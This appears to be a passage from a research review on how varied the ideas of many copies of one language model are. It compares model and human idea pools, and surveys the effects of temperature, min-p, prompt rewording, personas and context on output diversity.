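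The census also measures variety among copies of a single model by counting the different answers each model gave in its eight attempts at a prompt. The median model gave about 1.8 different answers per prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 gave about 1.2, so its eight copies usually all gave the same answer, while Phi-4 gave about five. These results are for models as companies serve them. In a separate test, 47 of the 105 services showed no drop in variety when Parikh requested a temperature of 0, so requesting 1.0 may not always have had its usual effect.

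Naming a tree is much easier than inventing something, and nothing in the prompt asks for an unusual tree. The census therefore shows what copies do by default. Parikh makes a rough comparison with humans for 20 categories, using a study in which American students listed examples. In 18 of those categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' first answers.

### Why a pool of models says little about copies of one

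Most of the shares above pool the answers of many models, so they don't show how much copies of a single model would vary. Suppose that 15 models together use the river in 80% of their metaphors. If each model uses it 80% of the time, ten copies of any one model have an 89% chance of producing at least one other metaphor. But if 12 of the models always use the river and the other three never do, even a million copies of one of the 12 would produce nothing else.

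In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, and their figures for the whole pool imply about 0.65 for two answers from different models. Differences between models account for about 44% of the pool's total variance, which a developer would lose by replacing the 15 models with copies of an average one. The long lists of metaphors came from only five of the 15 models. One of those five answered with a list 86% of the time, while none of OpenAI's models did. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each model has its own tail of unusual answers.

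Jiang and colleagues' evidence that different models give similar answers is also compatible with copies of one model being even more alike. For each query, the 50 most similar answers in their pool of 25 models came from an average of about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22.

Parikh's conformity score rises when a model gives answers that are unusual for a language model, so it does not measure variety among copies. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight of its attempts. Both answers are unusual enough to raise its score, but the eight copies contributed only one cheese and one fruit. Models with higher scores do tend to vary more from one attempt to the next, with a correlation of 0.85.

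The results most relevant to copies are therefore those from within a single model, namely the average similarity of about 0.8 and the one or two different words in eight attempts.

### What a tail is worth to a searcher

Extra draws can find the ideas in a tail, though rarer ideas take more draws. If one model had the same distribution as the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, a searcher would need about seven draws on average to get anything other than a river, and most of the draws would be repeats. This is manageable for someone who can make thousands of draws and discard the repeats quickly.

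Finding a particular answer can take far more draws. "Orange" made up only 3 of the 828 fruits in the census. At that rate, a searcher would need about 825 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it once. The models also tend to share a second choice, so draws that avoid the most common answer still tend to produce another common one. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

Eight or even 50 draws reveal little about rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of sets of eight draws and from 61% of sets of 50. If an answer never appears in 50 draws, its probability could still be as high as 6%, and a million draws would then produce it about 60,000 times. The experiments therefore measure a model's most common answers fairly well, but they cannot show how many different ideas a million copies would produce. Most of the embedding experiments also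 used top-p sampling, which prevents some rare answers from appearing at all.

An answer has to be good as well as rare. Jiang and colleagues did not study whether more varied answers were worse. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt increased measured variety, but they did not establish how it affected quality. Parikh checked 22 of the answers that only Phi-4 had given and judged 15 valid, including chrysanthemum and the mineral pectolite. Most of the other seven did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

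## Experiments that compare model ideas with human ideas

People working separately also repeat one another's ideas, so researchers need a human benchmark to judge copies of a model fairly. Ideally, the benchmark is a large set of ideas from people who worked on the same task without seeing one another's answers.

### How often people repeat one another

In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2011) studied 1,368 ideas from five university classes on innovation and product development, held between 2007 and 2009. Each class worked to one brief, such as products for college students costing less than $50, or new technology for teaching in classrooms. The students worked alone and typically submitted five ideas each. Then 230 raters read lists of about 80 ideas and grouped any that were "identical or essentially identical". Kornish and Ulrich treated two ideas as the same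 if at least 70% of the raters who saw both had grouped them together. By this standard, between 87% and 96% of each class's ideas were distinct. For example, the 2008 class submitted 290 product ideas, and 271 were distinct.

The number of repeats gives a clue to how many ideas remain to be found. Kornish and Ulrich took their method, called capture-recapture, from ecology. Suppose someone catches fish in a lake one at a time, marks each and throws it back. If marked fish soon turn up again, the lake holds few fish, and if nearly every catch is new, it holds many. In the same way, suppose that a class could have any of *T* ideas, all equally likely. Then *N* submissions contain on average about

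*T*(1 − e^(−*N*/*T*))

different ideas. For 290 submissions and 271 different ideas, *T* comes to about 2,100. Across the five classes, the estimates ran from about 1,100 for classroom technology to 2,700 for web-based products. They are rough, and the 95% interval for the 2008 product ideas runs from about 1,300 to 3,300.

They also depend on what counts as the same idea. If agreement among half the raters is enough to treat two ideas as the same, the 290 product ideas contain 252 different ones, and the formula estimates a total of about 1,000. Kornish and Ulrich also grouped the ideas into broad categories, such as products for travel. The 290 ideas covered 88 of an estimated 103 categories, so one class had found most of them.

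The formula's other weakness is that it assumes all ideas are equally likely. When Kornish and Ulrich allowed for the uneven frequencies they observed, the estimate for the 2008 class rose only from about 2,100 to 2,300. The error can be far larger for a very uneven source. The hypothetical top-heavy model described earlier can propose 1,000 ideas, but its first 100 draws contain only about 20 different ones, so the formula would estimate a total of about 20.

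### Simultaneous discovery

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus, by Newton and Leibniz, and the telephone, by Bell and Gray. Robert Merton's *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) reports on 264 such cases that he studied with Elinor Barber. Two people made the same discovery in 179 of them, three people in 51, and nine people in two. Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries are what need explaining.

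These lists cannot show how often people converge, because they record cases in which several people arrived at the same success and leave out the attempts that led elsewhere. A good search would also produce some convergence, since a well-defined problem may have only a few workable answers.

### How soon one model's ideas run out

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics, all about ways of prompting language models. The prompts varied because each included ten papers picked at random from a set on the topic and the titles of all the earlier ideas, with a request not to repeat them.

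An embedding model then compared each idea with every earlier one on its topic, and Si and colleagues counted it as a duplicate if its similarity to any of them was above 0.8. Later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off at about 200 per topic, or 5% of the 4,000. For comparison, Kornish and Ulrich's formula gives about 1,800 distinct ideas for 4,000 submissions from people drawing on 2,100 possible ideas.

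That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a similarity threshold becomes harder to pass as the pool grows. The last idea on a topic has to stay below 0.8 against 3,999 others, so a single accidental match disqualifies it. Suppose that one in every 200 pairs of different ideas exceeded the threshold, and that these accidental matches were spread evenly. Even a source that never repeated itself would then appear to level off at about 200 ideas. Si and colleagues chose 0.8 after reading pairs of ideas, so many of the matches are probably real. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to one prompt can have very similar embeddings and still contain different ideas. Also, no human pool of 4,000 ideas went through the same filter.

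The same threshold gave a very different result for product ideas. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, OpenAI's GPT-4 generated about 1,200 ideas in one long session for the brief that Kornish and Ulrich's product classes had worked on. The share of duplicates gave a capture-recapture estimate of about 3,700 different ideas that the model could produce in all. The estimate rose to about 4,700 when the prompt told the model to list short ideas, then make them bolder and more different, and then describe them.

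These totals are larger than Kornish and Ulrich's 2,100, but they do not show that GPT-4 had more ideas than the students. A program counted the model's duplicates, while people counted the students'. The two model studies also used different embedding models, so a similarity of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in both. Finally, GPT-4 had its earlier ideas in its context, while the formula assumes that each idea is drawn independently. If GPT-4 avoided repeating those ideas, the formula would overestimate the total. So neither the 200 nor the 3,700 can be treated as a general limit on what a model can produce.

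### Separate people and separate copies

A more direct method is to give people and a model the same brief and measure their ideas in the same way. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compares 200 human ideas for student products under $50 with 200 from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The human ideas came from a class of 50 business students in 2021, before chatbots were widely available. Half of the model's ideas came from the prompt the students had received, and half from a prompt that also included six successful ideas from another class.

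The average similarity between two students' ideas was 0.22, against 0.41 for GPT-4 with the plain prompt and 0.43 with the examples. The students wrote in more varied styles, with questions, jokes and personal stories, which might have made their ideas look more different than they were. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore had another model rewrite all 400 ideas as plain product descriptions. At least 80% of the gap remained, so most of it came from the products rather than the writing style.

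They also reanalyzed data from three other research groups. The models' ideas were more alike than the human ones in every comparison, but the gap varied greatly. When Stevenson and colleagues asked for unusual uses of objects in 2022, the average similarity was 0.17 for the ideas of 42 Dutch students and 0.19 for GPT-3's. When Hubert and colleagues asked for the consequences of imaginary events, the averages were 0.11 for people and 0.27 for GPT-4.

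Terwiesch and colleagues then tested newer models on the student products. They scored each pool's diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between its ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Release | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Students | | 0.773 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | February 2025 | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o, in lists of 100 | August 2024 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | March 2023 | 0.585 |
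| o3-mini, in lists of 100 | January 2025 | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | August 2024 | 0.452 |

The last row is the most relevant to copies. In most of these tests, the model wrote long lists, so it could see its earlier ideas and move on to different ones. Ideas sampled from a few of GPT-4o's long lists had a diversity score of 0.679. When it wrote just one idea in each of many separate sessions, as copies working alone would, the score fell to 0.452. A likely reason is that every session began with one of the model's most typical products, which a long list uses up early.

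Newer models in the table did not consistently do better. GPT-4 Turbo came close to the students, while o3-mini, released nine months later, repeatedly proposed desk organizers. A pool of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, which is not significantly different from the students' score, but copies of one model cannot provide such a mixture.

Terwiesch and colleagues also tested whether a larger pool of GPT-4o's ideas would come closer to the students' ideas. For each of the 200 student ideas, they found the nearest idea in the pool and measured the distance between the two as 1 minus their similarity. Increasing the pool from 100 to 1,000 ideas reduced the average distance by only about an eighth, from 0.546 to 0.478, though it was still falling at 1,000. The distance for the student idea that was hardest to match fell more slowly, from 0.762 to 0.711.

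### Shared habits in tests and research

A list of product ideas can be narrow because the market is narrow. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 102 people and 22 models three standard creativity tests that leave the subject more open. In the first, participants listed unusual uses for a book, fork, table, hammer or pair of pants. In the second, they began with a given word and wrote a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the last. In the third, they named ten nouns that were as unrelated as possible. The answers are short and have a fixed form, which limits the effect of writing style. The main statistical comparison used only one model from each of seven families.

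Researchers used an embedding model to compare each person's full set of answers with every other person's, and each model's with every other model's. The models matched or outscored people on the originality of individual responses, but their responses were much more alike than people's. Telling the models to be more creative made their responses only slightly more varied. The models came from different companies, which suggests that some of the similarity comes from something they share, such as overlapping training text or similar training methods.

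*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares how people and models approach a research problem. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, a model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it. Nine other model settings then each proposed a new idea based on the titles and abstracts of those works. GPT-5.4-mini, which was also one of the nine, assigned every idea one of seven reasons for doing the research and one of seven kinds of method. Its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers.

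The models relied heavily on combining existing work. Between 47% and 64% of their ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the published ideas. Between 23% and 39% were proposals to combine or unify existing methods, compared with 5% of the published ideas. People more often replaced one part of a method or separated two effects that earlier work had confused.

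Chen and colleagues report the entropy of each distribution, which converts to an effective number of categories. The published papers used the equivalent of about six equally common reasons, while the models used between 2.9 and 4.4. The gap was smaller for methods, where the papers used the equivalent of six and the models used between 4.1 and 5.5.

Each model wrote one idea for each of 11,683 reading lists, so this experiment resembles a large group of copies that have each read different papers. The ideas must have covered many subjects, but about half or more gave the same kind of reason for the research. Chen and colleagues also tested two models with summaries of the full papers, and the richer reading did not help. Letting two models reason at length before answering made their ideas more concentrated. For one of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas that aimed to connect separate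 work rose from 50% to 71%.

The task may explain some of this concentration. The prompt told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which encourages them to connect those papers. But the preference persisted when Chen and colleagues tried other wordings. The human ideas had also been through months of experiments, discussion and peer review. Researchers often learn which part of a method to replace only by watching it fail, but the models had to propose an idea from a few abstracts.

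### How fair the comparisons are

*Prompting Diverse Ideas* acknowledges that ideas pooled from separate people have an advantage over a list from one session. A company choosing between hiring a person and opening one chat window could reasonably object to that comparison. But to judge whether copies can replace separate inventors, the right comparison is between many people and many separate sessions, and GPT-4o did worse in separate sessions than it did with lists.

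Most of the studies also gave people and models the same instructions, which leaves copies of a model with almost nothing to make them differ. Terwiesch and colleagues raised GPT-4o's diversity score to 0.757 by assigning personas at random, so varied prompts can restore much of the diversity that identical instructions remove.

The human groups were narrow as well. The product ideas came from students in one course at one university, and Si and colleagues' experts were mostly doctoral students in a single field. A wider range of people would probably have produced more varied ideas, which might have made the gap larger. In online studies, participants may also use chatbots. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their 114 participants as suspected bots.

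The age of the models tested is a more serious limitation. The main product comparison used a model from 2023, and the newest model in its follow-up tests dates from February 2025. Only Chen and colleagues tested models released in 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the nine models in that experiment, those two gave the most varied reasons for research, but their reasons were still clearly more concentrated than those in the published papers. However, the experiment gave each copy different material to read. None of these studies compares many copies of a 2026 model with the same number of people working on a single brief.

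### Average quality against spread

Varied ideas are of little use to an inventor if they are all bad. Terwiesch and colleagues asked college-age Americans how likely they would be to buy each product, and about 20 people rated each idea. The average purchase probability was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's with the plain prompt and 49.3% for GPT-4's with the examples. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas among the 400. Rewriting the students' ideas in the model's style hardly changed their scores, so GPT-4's advantage did not come from how its ideas were written.

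Si and colleagues found a similar contrast in research ideas. They asked 49 experts to write one idea each and had 79 experts score the human and model ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel. The model's ideas were the best-ranked from a large pool, and most of the experts had thought of theirs on the spot. Still, the study shows that a model can write ideas that look original individually, even when it repeats itself heavily across thousands of them.

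As Terwiesch and colleagues explain, the quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies. An invented example shows how these factors trade off. Suppose people's ideas have an average score of 40 with a standard deviation of 10, follow a bell curve and never repeat. One model's ideas average 46 but have a standard deviation of only 7. Another model's ideas average 46 with a standard deviation of 10, but that model has only 200 different ideas, all equally likely. The table gives the expected score of the best idea in each set.

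| Ideas in the set | People | Model with narrower quality | Model with 200 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.4 | 56.8 | 61.3 |
| 100 | 65.1 | 63.6 | 70.2 |
| 1,000 | 72.4 | 68.7 | 73.4 |
| 10,000 | 78.5 | 73.0 | 73.5 |

Both models lead in small sets because their ideas are better on average. People overtake the model whose ideas vary less in quality at about 27 ideas, because the best idea in a large set depends more on the spread of quality than on the average. The model with only 200 distinct ideas stays ahead until about 1,500 ideas, after which it produces only repeats.

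In the product study, GPT-4's ideas covered a narrower range of subjects than the students' ideas, but their quality scores varied about as much. People also run out of different ideas. If they stopped at 2,100, as Kornish and Ulrich estimated for one class, their best score would level off at about 74.5, one point above the model's. A model with a long tail of rare ideas could keep raising its best score with more attempts.

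The advantage of a wider range also depends on whether the extra ideas are good. Kornish and Ulrich found no sign that ideas with few similar ones in the set were more valuable. In half of their ten tests, raters gave higher scores to ideas that had more similar ones, possibly because many people notice the same need when it is widespread. In Terwiesch and colleagues' data, the less a student's idea resembled anything GPT-4 had proposed, the less people wanted to buy it.

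These are averages, though, and a search for the best idea depends on exceptional ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues found that the students and GPT-4 had produced the same number of ideas that were above the median in both purchase probability and novelty. The raters were also judging short descriptions of cheap consumer goods. People may undervalue a product unlike anything they have seen, and a study of purchase intentions would not detect that mistake.

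## Experiments that vary temperature, prompts, personas and contexts

Copies with identical instructions differ only through random sampling, but a user can change the sampling or the instructions. Changing the temperature or the wording of the prompt for every copy alters the distribution they all share. Giving each copy a different persona or different texts to read can give each its own distribution.

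### Temperature

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, whether they are good or bad. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to separate these effects. Precision is the share of a model's output that is acceptable, judged against a reference such as human writing. Recall is the share of acceptable texts that the model covers.

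The kite example shows how a high temperature can reduce both. The earlier table listed only three materials, but a vocabulary might also contain 100,000 tokens that make no sense at that point. Suppose these tokens equally share a total probability of 0.1% at temperature 1.

| Temperature | Probability of "paper" | Probability of a nonsense token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.3 | 13% | 5% |
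| 1.5 | 12% | 25% |
| 2 | 3% | 86% |

Raising the temperature at first makes the rare but sensible option more likely. As the temperature rises further, nonsense tokens dominate because there are so many of them, so the model is less likely to propose a paper frame at temperature 2 than at temperature 1.

Verine and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. Let *S* be the share of all possible texts of *L* tokens that are acceptable, and *Z* the largest gap between the scores of any two tokens. At temperature *T*, precision cannot exceed

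*S* × e^(*ZL*/*T*)

As *T* rises, the exponential falls toward 1 and the limit falls toward *S*, which is tiny because most strings of tokens are gibberish. A similar limit applies to recall. Verine and colleagues estimate that the share of the vocabulary that accounts for 90% of the probability at a typical step is about 0.03% in programming problems and about 4% in stories.

They also tested whether temperature can bring back options that training has made too rare. They trained models to write a pair of two-digit numbers and the remainder when their product is divided by 97, on data in which some leading digits appeared too rarely. As the temperature rose, recall increased at first and then fell to zero. They also ran Llama 3.1 models on 165 programming problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. They used pass@1 as the measure of precision and the gain from pass@1 to pass@100 as the measure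 of recall. On these problems and in story writing, raising the temperature improved recall little or not at all before reducing it. Changing the training objective worked better. In a small model fine-tuned on stories, one new objective raised recall from 8.9% to 12.6% with almost no loss of precision.

Raising the temperature within a moderate range adds some variety. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) divide the average embedding distance between a model's outputs by the average distance between people's outputs on the same task, so a ratio of 1 means equal variety. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, unusual uses for objects and smartphone slogans. In all nine combinations of model and task, the ratio was higher at the highest temperature than at the lowest.

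The comparison used only ten outputs per setting and no temperature above 1.3. Raising the temperature also left a large gap. For Claude's unusual uses, going from 0.3 to 1.0 added 0.14 to the ratio, which was still only about 0.3. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) likewise reports that a higher temperature does not close the gap between GPT-4o's product ideas and people's.

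### Min-p and the dispute about it

Min-p sampling is meant to allow a high temperature without producing nonsense. It removes every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability. With a fraction of one tenth, it would remove all the nonsense tokens from the kite example, even at temperature 2, and keep all three materials. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced the method, reports better quality and diversity than with top-p sampling, especially at high temperatures.

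Jiang and colleagues therefore tried min-p in their study of repeated prompts. This setting slightly reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers would have to restore variety during training.

Schaeffer and colleagues reject that conclusion. The failure of one sampling rule is weak evidence about other methods, and Jiang and colleagues did not show that any change to training would work better. Schaeffer and colleagues also doubt that min-p increases diversity at all, based on *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), an earlier paper by Schaeffer and others that reanalyzed the human ratings behind the original claims. The ratings first published left out a third of the scores collected, and the full set showed no advantage for min-p in quality or diversity.

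A second round of human ratings favoured min-p in two conditions, at temperatures of 2 and 3. But min-p scored lower on both quality and diversity in those conditions than at lower temperatures, so a user who wanted either would not choose those settings. The 61.2% figure is therefore good evidence that min-p leaves most of the repetition in place, but weak evidence about what prompts or personas can do.

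Temperature and min-p both act on single tokens, and according to *Intent Factored Generation*, such methods often just produce paraphrases of the same response. The paper instead proposes sampling a short plan, such as a few keywords, at a high temperature, then writing the full response from that plan at a lower temperature. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) uses a version of this method that samples the plan at a temperature of 1.2. The variety still comes from token sampling, but the random choices are made on words that decide what the response is about.

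### Rewording the prompt

Unlike temperature, a new prompt can change which ideas the model ranks highest. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, using the same 15 models and 12 topics as before. The first asked for a creative metaphor, the second for an original and memorable one without clichés, and the third for one inspired by an unexpected domain. The fourth addressed the model as a poet known for startling imagery. The fifth told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different.

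The poet prompt had the largest effect on the embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the embeddings' effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. The average for a single model rose from 17.4 to 28.9. Longer answers do not explain the gain, since the poet prompt produced the shortest answers.

The number of ideas hardly changed. When a language model labelled the main idea of each answer, the effective number of ideas was 3.34 with the original prompt, 3.99 with the poet prompt and 3.97 with the instruction to differ from other models. None of the changes was statistically significant. But the most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings.

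The share of unclassifiable answers rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers may contain ideas too unusual for the labels, in which case the count misses some variety. They may also be too ornate to convey a clear idea. The labels cover answers pooled from different models, so they do not show how many ideas copies of one model would add.

All the copies in this test received the same new wording, so an instruction to avoid the obvious answer may lead them all to give the same second choice.

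### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers in one response, with an estimated probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee. To list five, the model has to go beyond the most typical joke. A program then picks one at random according to the estimated probabilities. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose the method as a remedy for mode collapse, which they attribute to human raters' preference for familiar text.

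Verbalized sampling, which asks a model to list answers with their probabilities, increases diversity compared with asking for one answer, but the list may matter more than the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares it with a plain request to list all the answers to a question, measuring coverage, the percentage of the possible answers that a model's list included. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model's coverage was 92.4% with the plain request, 93.8% when the request also asked for probabilities, and 89.3% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

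The benefit for separate copies depends on whether they write different lists. If a million copies all write nearly the same five jokes, choosing among them at random will still produce little more than those five.

Having a program make the random choice solves one problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that tuned models can state a distribution correctly and still fail to draw from it. One of its prompts includes a statement that the model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs and an instruction to match the target distribution. In *SimpleStrat*, a model asked to play rock paper scissors chose rock 99 times in 100.

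*SimpleStrat* uses stratified sampling, which divides the possible answers into groups and samples from each. On questions with several correct answers, this method found up to five times as many. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes another method, String Seed of Thought, which places random strings in the context. These strings can make two copies choose differently, for example between rock and paper, but they contain no information about the options.

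### Personas

Deng and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between personas and separate people. Their human sample was 99 people, after they excluded participants who had spent much of the session away from the survey. Each person gave ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time. GPT-4o did the same task in 99 separate sessions under each of three conditions. The first used no persona. The second gave each session the persona of a different creative figure from the fitness industry. The third gave each session an ordinary persona, such as a retired politician or an award-winning ink chemist, drawn at random from a public set of 200,000 synthetic descriptions.

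Deng and colleagues had a model sort each idea by the kind of fitness it serves, the psychological need it meets and the form of the product. These have nine, nine and ten categories, which gives 810 possible combinations. They avoided embeddings, which in their data were very similar for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope.

| Source | Combinations in ten first ideas | Combinations in all 990 ideas | New categories per further idea |
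|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.99 | 208 | 1.020 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 5.98 | 89 | 1.023 |
| GPT-4o, creative figures | 8.51 | 164 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 9.47 | 208 | 0.875 |

The first column shows how widely the first ideas from separate sources vary, measured over repeated random groups of ten. Ordinary personas spread the first ideas about as widely as people did. The last column shows how many new categories a single source adds per idea, with a maximum of three. People and GPT-4o without a persona added them equally slowly, which Deng and colleagues call fixation. Ordinary personas made GPT-4o slower still. A persona stays in the context throughout the session, so it affects the tenth idea as well as the first.

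Deng and colleagues reduced fixation by having the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different, and then expand them. In groups of 83 sources, this method with ordinary personas produced 240 combinations, while people working normally produced 196. The gain over personas alone was smaller when the model wrote its ideas one at a time. People who revised their own lists in a similar way did not improve.

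The conditions ranked in the same order in two newer models, but first ideas generated without a persona were less varied than in the older model. Ten first ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol covered an average of 4.2 of the 28 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people. Ten ideas with identical categories would cover three categories. Ordinary personas also spread first ideas less widely in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-4o, so results from an older model may overstate how much such personas help a newer one.

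An earlier experiment with stories found a smaller effect. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) used OpenAI's o1-preview to create ten personas that differed in culture, thinking style, profession and other traits. GPT-4o then wrote 30 three-sentence plots for each persona, all about an adventure on another planet. The average similarity was 0.874 between plots by the same persona and 0.829 between plots by different personas.

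Thirty plots written from a prompt without a persona had an average similarity of 0.910. Comparing the persona plots with these overstates the effect of personas, because GPT-4 wrote the plots without a persona in 30 separate runs, while GPT-4o wrote the persona plots in long lists. The difference between 0.874 and 0.829 is a fairer measure of the effect of changing the persona.

Azad and Baten used very simple personas, 32 profiles covering every combination of two levels on five personality traits. The table gives their ratio of model variety to human variety, both at temperature 1.

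| Task | Model | No persona | 32 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Unusual uses | GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Unusual uses | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Slogans | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Slogans | GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Slogans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Stories | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Stories | GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
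| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The profiles helped in eight of the nine cases and brought slogans close to the human level. Some of the gain may be a change of tone, because these ratios come from embeddings and the instructions told the models to let personality affect style and framing as well as the idea. The embeddings may also have exaggerated the original gap, since the models' ratios without personas were already between 0.72 and 0.94 when Azad and Baten sorted the unusual uses by concept.

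### Choosing a set of personas

Personas drawn at random can resemble one another. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing five personas for Google's Gemma-4-31B. One method picks a set that represents the pool well. Another picks personas that are as far apart as possible. The most elaborate method has a model repeatedly rewrite personas, keeps new ones that are far from the rest, and then picks five that are far apart.

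When the task was to list unusual uses for objects, five random personas increased the spread of the answers' embeddings by 8.7%, while the evolved personas increased it by 78.8%. The number of categories per 25 uses rose from about seven without personas to about eight with random ones and eleven with evolved ones. On the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected, the average similarity was 0.946 without personas, 0.864 with random ones and 0.798 with evolved ones.

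The evolved personas modestly lowered the usefulness ratings that a model gave the uses, from 4.30 to 4.08. Combining these personas with a prompt designed to increase creativity gave much more variety but lowered the rating to 3.38.

In all six direct comparisons, sets of personas chosen to be far apart gave more varied answers than sets chosen to represent the pool. A representative sample may therefore be a poor choice for a search. But the distance between personas only loosely predicted the distance between answers. Across 14 ways of choosing personas, the correlation was 0.40 for unusual uses, with an interval that included zero, and 0.55 for the open-ended requests.

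The number of personas also limits how much variety they can add. If copies use *m* personas equally often, the entropy of the pooled ideas is at most log₂ *m* plus the average entropy of the ideas from one persona. The effective number of ideas, calculated from entropy, is therefore at most *m* times the typical number for one persona, and it reaches that limit only if no two personas ever produce the same idea. With 32 personas, a million copies would include about 31,000 with each persona, and those would again differ only through random sampling.

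### Different documents and earlier attempts

A document can supply facts that the model's weights do not contain, whereas a persona adds a few words about an imagined person. There is less evidence on documents than on personas. Two studies described earlier gave each attempt different papers to read, and both still found heavy repetition. But neither had a comparison group in which every attempt used the same papers, so the effect of varying the papers is unknown.

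Wan and Kalman cite work by Bordas and colleagues, who tested ways of breaking fixation and found that adding new, unrelated knowledge worked best. This suggests that material from outside the problem may vary ideas more than another paper on the same topic would, though an unrelated fact can also act as a random starting point.

A context can instead contain earlier attempts. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues compared separate draws with two methods that let the model see its earlier answers. The model either wrote all the answers in a single list or wrote them one at a time, with the previous ones in its context. Both methods produced more diverse answers than separate draws.

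A record of earlier ideas helps a copy avoid exact repeats, but it does not guarantee a different kind of idea. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4o could see all its earlier ideas, yet each new one added only about one new category out of a possible three. Copies that need one another's answers also have to wait for them, which loses some of the speed of working in parallel. A record of a million attempts would be too long for a copy to read in full, so someone would have to decide what each copy sees.

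### Starting points and expertise

Deng and colleagues attribute the variety of people's ideas to "knowledge partitioning", which means that each person knows only a small and particular part of what humanity knows. A birdwatcher might propose a hiking app based on migration routes because so much of what that person remembers is about birds. A model combines the writing of millions of people into one distribution, and a persona directs a copy toward one part of it. They treat the persona as a cue for sampling and do not claim that it transfers any human ability.

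On this account, a persona mostly supplies a different starting point. This can help when the necessary knowledge is already in the weights but the model seldom uses it, as when the ink chemist persona leads to a chemical idea that the plain prompt would almost never produce. A persona cannot supply a fact that is missing from the weights, and it may not correct an error that every copy has learned. A document or an experimental result can supply the fact and correct the error, so giving copies different material to read could come closer to giving them separate expertise.

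Specialists raise a group's chance of success when they are good at different problems, as the earlier calculation with ten solvers showed. The persona experiments measured how varied the ideas were, and sometimes how raters judged them, but not whether one persona could solve a problem that another could not. Ordinary personas could produce product ideas as varied as people's and still all fail on the same technical difficulty.

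Someone has to supply copies of a model with the kinds of differences that people get from their own lives. Azad and Baten combined personality traits by rule, Wan and Kalman had a model write the personas, and Deng and colleagues drew theirs from a synthetic collection. Personas written by a model may have the same narrowness they are meant to correct. Moon and colleagues started with a densely clustered pool and roughly doubled its extent only by adding a program that rewarded distance from existing personas. No human had to invent each persona, but Moon and colleagues still had to decide what kind of difference the program should reward.

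## Comparisons of models before and after preference tuning

Prompts and personas can only draw on the variety that training has left in a model. Nearly all the experiments described so far used post-trained models, because those are what companies offer. If post-training causes much of the repetition, developers could reduce the repetition by training differently or running copies of a base model.

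### The optimum of preference tuning

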